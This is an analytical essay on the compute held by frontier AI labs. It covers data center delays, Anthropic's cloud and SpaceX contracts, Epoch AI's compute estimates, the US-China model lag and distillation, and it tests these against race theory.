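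龙 lists site selection, grid connection, government permits, local opposition and parts shortages as causes of delay. Working sites can also face legal trouble. In July 2026, a lawsuit sought a court order to shut down the gas turbines that power SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center, on the grounds that SpaceX lacked the required permits. 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令* ("SpaceX's Colossus data center faces a shutdown order") notes that this could endanger part of the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

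*OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that labs are looking for smaller sites while gigawatt projects are behind schedule. According to 李, in *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”* ("OpenAI and Anthropic start competing for small orders"), Anthropic has looked for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts in Britain and northern Europe, and OpenAI has done the same in northern Europe. Getting a few megawatts at a site that already has power is often quicker than waiting for a large new one. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, 30 megawatts supports about 36,000 H100-equivalents, so it would take more than 30 of these small sites to match the computing capacity of a gigawatt site.

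Many small sites can't fully replace a large one, because compute is less divisible for large training runs than for serving customers. Jabez Tan of the research firm Structure Research, whom 李 cites, explains that training a large model usually requires many chips working together in one cluster, whereas a lab can divide customers' requests among several smaller clusters. Small sites may still help research indirectly if a lab moves customers' requests to them and frees space in its large clusters.

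In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, a lab whose entire expansion runs three months late has about 71% of the compute it planned and reaches the milestone at most three months late. In a contest with stages, the same delay could make the lab lose a stage it would otherwise have won.

### Contracts and cancellation

A lab often has to order capacity years before it knows whether it can pay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that ordering too little could send customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Its commitments may therefore be well below what it could afford if demand grows as expected.

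Anthropic must pay many of these bills whether or not it uses the capacity. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion on these terms, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). But Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so a delay at a data center delays the bill.

Anthropic, which rents most of its capacity, spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Some of its power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

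The agreements between Anthropic and SpaceX are easier to end. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the original price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. By October, the two companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares their filings and finds that neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. After those dates, either can leave on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

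Because SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, a cancellation could move compute from one lab to the other. Suppose Anna has 150 units of compute, including 30 she rents from Ben, and Ben uses 100. Her ratio is 1.5. If Ben takes back the 30 units and uses them himself, she has 120 to his 130, and her ratio falls to 0.92.

SpaceX told regulators that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX says it is training its model Grok 5 at Colossus 2, one of the sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). The older site, Colossus 1, may be less useful to SpaceX's own lab. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips.

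Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for compute and can cancel on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Capacity rented on such terms could move to another company within a single stage of a race.

### Which budget to compare

A fixed budget is a stock that a player can spend at any time, whereas chip-hours are a flow that arrives steadily and that a lab has to use as it comes. Cash is the closest thing a lab has to a stock, although rising prices can reduce what it buys. For example, H100 rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026.

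A long-term compute contract works more like a budget that refills than a stock. It secures a large total in advance, but a lab can't use capacity in 2027 that a cloud company will deliver in 2029. The contract also makes it harder to save for later, because the lab still pays for chips it leaves idle.

If each lab's compute arrived in equal amounts before each stage, the threshold budget ratio in an all-pay contest to two wins would be between 1 and 1.33, depending on how much compute the labs could save for later stages. That is lower than the 1.5 for fixed budgets, but large, infrequent deliveries could raise it again.

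The choice of figure can change which lab appears to be ahead. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of which are for computing, come to $900.9 billion through 2045, according to EconoTimes. Of this, $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030 and $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026. OpenAI expected in August to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, as 龙 reports. Anthropic's total is 1.2 times that amount, but its obligations through 2030 are 0.6 times that amount. Neither ratio is exact, because OpenAI's figure is a forecast and Anthropic's are signed obligations, but the 0.6 ratio is much more meaningful because it compares similar years.

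| Question | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Who is advancing faster now? | Installed compute that each lab uses for research |
| Who can bid more over the next year? | Research spending for that year, adjusted for the price of compute |
| Can one lab guarantee a win? | Research compute each can obtain before the race ends, and when it arrives |
| Can a lab keep paying if demand falls? | Its total commitments against its own expected revenue |

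The guarantee depends as much on when the race ends as on the size of the budget. If the decisive milestone arrives in late 2027, compute a lab has ordered for 2030 can't help it get there first. The order may even hurt its chances if the lab has to cut research spending to pay for it.

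## What the labs' compute and model results show

At the end of 2025, the five American labs with the most compute were within a factor of three of one another. Epoch AI published estimates for all five in September 2026, each with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
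| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and DeepMind's likely share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and the lab's likely share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Size of its data centers |

OpenAI's figure is one of the better supported. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI converted this to chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

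Epoch AI bases its figure for Anthropic mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate may be biased, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. For Google and Meta, it starts with the chips the parent company owns, subtracts those not yet running, and estimates how much of the rest goes to the AI lab. DeepMind's share could be from a third to two thirds. Epoch AI describes its estimate of the Meta lab's share as "unfortunately pretty rough".

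The order of the labs is therefore uncertain. OpenAI and DeepMind could easily be in the opposite order, although Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI.

### Research compute and growth

OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research. If it divided its chips in the same proportion as its spending, it had about 720,000 H100-equivalents for research. On that assumption, OpenAI had only 1.2 times Anthropic's research compute, although it had almost 1.5 times Anthropic's total compute.

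The difference is larger in dollars. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, twice as much as Anthropic. Epoch AI suggests several reasons why Anthropic seems to have so many chips for what it spent. Much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year, and it uses many custom chips from Amazon and Google, which may be cheaper than Nvidia's.

So OpenAI's research budget was between 1.2 and 2 times Anthropic's. In an all-pay contest to three wins, a player needs 1.67 times its rival's budget to guarantee victory, so OpenAI could guarantee a win over Anthropic at the high end of that range but not at the low end. DeepMind may have had more research compute than either. Google's research spending is weak evidence for a figure of about a million H100-equivalents.

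Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI and DeepMind in compute. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, its estimated compute grew by a factor of 5.7, from 209,000 H100-equivalents to 1.19 million. OpenAI's grew by a factor of 4.5 and DeepMind's by 3.8, though the 2024 figure for DeepMind is little more than a guess.

You found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If it kept to that plan, Anthropic's spending has risen from about 42% of OpenAI's in 2025 to perhaps 75%.

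### Did the labs with more compute lead?

The December 2025 compute estimates are best compared with models from the first half of 2026, because a lab needs months to turn compute into a finished model.

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI described Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leaders in language models. It judged DeepMind to be behind them in agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming task with little help, and said that Meta was spending heavily to catch up.

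However, DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic (the chance is about 80% if the errors in Epoch AI's two estimates are independent). Meta's lab may have had nearly as much as Anthropic, but its models were further behind. A difference of this size didn't determine which lab had the better models.

Later rankings changed quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in October 2026. In November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. These models depend on compute the labs used in 2026, and there are no comparable estimates of that compute for all three labs. But the three labs' compute was within a factor of 1.5 at the start of the year, and all three were at or near the top by the end of it.

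Under Gan's formula, a lab with between 50% and 82% of its rival's research compute finishes one to four months later if both start level. Ordinary setbacks can delay a lab by that much, so OpenAI's advantage might be hard to see. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026.

Anthropic's revenue is also higher than one would expect from its compute. 龙 reported in September that Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. But the companies count sales differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models on the cloud companies' platforms, while OpenAI no longer receives any share of what Microsoft earns by running OpenAI's models.

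Successful models also earn money that labs can spend on compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed several large agreements for more capacity. In the third quarter it spent 58% of its revenue on compute. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that this share had risen. If the labs with the best models have the most compute in 2027, it may be because their models earned the money to buy it.

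### The United States and China

The difference between American and Chinese labs is much larger, so it should be easier to see in the results, but it is also harder to measure. Epoch AI (2026) doesn't yet cover Chinese labs because its researchers know the American industry better.

Other estimates differ from Parrack's nine to one for the two countries' total compute, depending on what they count. Dan Wang gives about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Pilz and Khan (December 2026) project about ten to one between the five largest developers on each side, with an 80% interval from 6 to 18.

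The most relevant figure for a race between labs is Parrack's estimate that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. This is hard to reconcile with a ten-to-one ratio between the five American labs in the table and China's top five. If both figures were right, and OpenAI had 3.5 times as much compute as the largest Chinese lab, that Chinese lab would hold about 80% of the compute of China's top five. That seems unlikely, so the two figures probably refer to different dates or count different things.

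Wang thinks the American labs lead by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag may reach up to nine months.

Most systematic measurements compare the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed model, which is available only through its developer or a partner. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is a rough guide to China's lag.

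Sebastian Raschka calculated this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) from the scores Artificial Analysis publishes. Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and in October 2026 it measured the lag in cybersecurity separately. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates the nine with public questions from the eight with private questions.

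| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models, in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis scores, December 2026 | About 3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

These lags are short for such a large difference in compute. OpenAI's compute doubled about every six months in 2024 and 2025. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute therefore has what OpenAI had 20 months earlier, and a lab with 1/3.5 of it has what OpenAI had 11 months earlier. Gan's formula, which assumes both labs start level, gives a lag of 15 months at a ratio of ten to one and about eight months at 3.5 to one.

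At a ratio of 3.5 to one, the formula agrees with Wang's estimate and with the private benchmarks. This is weak support, because Gan designed the formula for a future period in which AI greatly speeds up research. At ten to one, every measured lag is well below the formula's prediction.

Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud companies, also does worse than its resources might suggest. By Raschka's calculation, its Ergo model, the best American open-weight model, is about six months behind the best closed models, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about three months behind. But Epoch AI doesn't know how much of Amazon's compute goes to developing its own models, so the comparison may reflect Amazon's priorities more than the value of compute.

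### What the benchmarks may miss

Part of the answer may be that the lags are longer than they look. Open models are about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. A developer can prepare a model for a public test, and the test's answers can end up in the training data by accident.

Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each open model with the earliest closed model with the same Artificial Analysis score. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was 2.2 months behind. A reader of *How far behind are open models* used score thresholds on another test and found the same model five months behind three closed models and eight to nine months behind two others. The author agreed with the reader.

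The lag can also change suddenly. One of these analyses finds the largest gap on record, 9.8 months, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The other finds the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek R1 a month later.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, explain such swings as a cycle in which a leading lab makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three periods (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each period's models on benchmarks from that time, because old benchmarks become too easy to tell newer models apart. The time open models took to match the first closed model halved from each period to the next.

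That measures how long it takes to catch up with the model that led at the start of a period, but the leader may have released a better one by then. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests closed labs may be able to extend their lead by training directly on user feedback.

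Benchmarks also test one copy of a model at a time. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the American advantage lies in being able to run about ten times as many AI workers as China. Parrack argues similarly and adds that this advantage would remain even if the two countries' models were equally good.

A lab with little compute can therefore match a rival's model and still have a much smaller business. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Limited compute is one possible reason, but prices and access to foreign customers also affect revenue.

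Finally, published comparisons leave out models that nobody outside the lab can use. If an American lab keeps a model to itself for three months and a Chinese lab releases its own immediately, the real lag is three months longer than the measured one. For example, the model whose release OpenAI canceled didn't appear in the rankings.

### Efficiency and copying

Chinese labs may also get more out of each chip. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in written testimony that the labs focus on efficiency because export controls, weaker domestic chips and a shortage of capital limit their compute. RAND estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and connecting so many chips makes the engineering harder.

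DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company was constrained by the ban on advanced chips, never by a lack of money, according to TIME. Because money can't fully make up for the ban, comparing the two sides' budgets in dollars would overstate how much research a Chinese lab can do.

Efficiency can explain a short lag only while the follower's methods are better than the leader's. Chinese labs that release their weights often also describe how they trained the model, so American labs can use the same methods on many more chips.

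The more disputed explanation is distillation (training on a stronger model's output). The technique is common and isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In July 2026, Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said unauthorized distillation was helping Chinese companies close the gap rapidly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it on a large scale.

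Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think distillation only partly explains why Chinese labs have narrowed the gap with American ones. According to Reuters (November 2026), Chinese officials defended distillation in talks as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

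Anthropic and both governments have an interest in the outcome of this dispute. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Chinese officials would like Chinese engineers to get the credit. But the accusation fits the results well, because copying would explain why the lags stay short despite the gap in compute. Copying can't put a follower ahead, because the follower can copy only an existing model and needs time to collect its output and train on it.

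The short lags also fit the opposing argument. Cloutier and colleagues describe rivals identifying and reproducing a leader's key advances, and treat distillation as a way to speed this up. Publications, rumors and researchers who change jobs would produce the same short lags without any breach of a company's terms. In that case, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag somewhat, but not to the 15 months that the formula gives.

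A crackdown on distillation could help separate the two explanations if nothing else changed, but Ahmed describes Chinese labs as under pressure from export controls, immature domestic chips and action against distillation all at once. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the three caused it.

### How the three views compare with the results

Comparing the labs' compute and model results cannot isolate the effect of compute, because there are few labs and they differ in many other ways. That would take an experiment that gives labs with the same staff and methods different amounts of compute, and nobody has run one.

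A change in export rules may be the closest substitute. TIME reports that rules announced in January 2026 could let Chinese companies obtain 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so these chips would equal about three quarters of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If the chips arrived and the lag shortened soon afterward, that would be better evidence about the value of compute than any comparison between existing labs.

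Comparing the American labs with each other reveals little about the budget-ratio view, because with ratios this close to the thresholds and more than two competitors, almost any result is consistent with the theory. Comparing American labs with Chinese ones is more informative, since even a compute ratio of 3.5 to one is well above 2, the most that any number of equal all-pay stages requires. As the view would predict, no Chinese lab has taken the overall lead. But the compute-as-speed view also predicts that a lab with more compute will usually be ahead. A clear counterexample to the budget-ratio view would be a lab that was far above its threshold, spent its compute sensibly and still lost. We can't look for one until a race has ended, and no lab has yet reached a final milestone such as superintelligence.

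The view that more compute makes a lab faster fits the Chinese labs better. They haven't been shut out of the stages they lost, and they reach each level of capability some months after the American labs. To match the length of that lag, the view has to assume either copying or a compute ratio nearer 3.5 than 10. It fits the American labs less well, because differences in compute of up to a factor of two seem to matter less among them than other advantages and setbacks.

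Lags between labs could also grow if compute growth slows. Epoch AI expects that OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually be unable to expand their compute faster than the industry. If together they began with 20% of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to slow unless chip production sped up. If compute doubled only once a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would have what the leader had 40 months earlier, instead of 20.

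None of these labs has behaved like the follower in a patent race who stops spending. Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI but increased its spending faster. Meta spent more after falling behind. Chinese labs continue to compete with far less revenue than their American rivals. This doesn't contradict the theory that leads and stakes decide races, because all of these labs can earn money before the race ends.

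SpaceX comes closest to giving up a stage. Its lab, SpaceXAI, had the least compute of the five, and its agreement with Anthropic covers all of the Colossus 1 data center. Epoch AI puts that site at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. But SpaceX was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what the lab had at the end of 2025.
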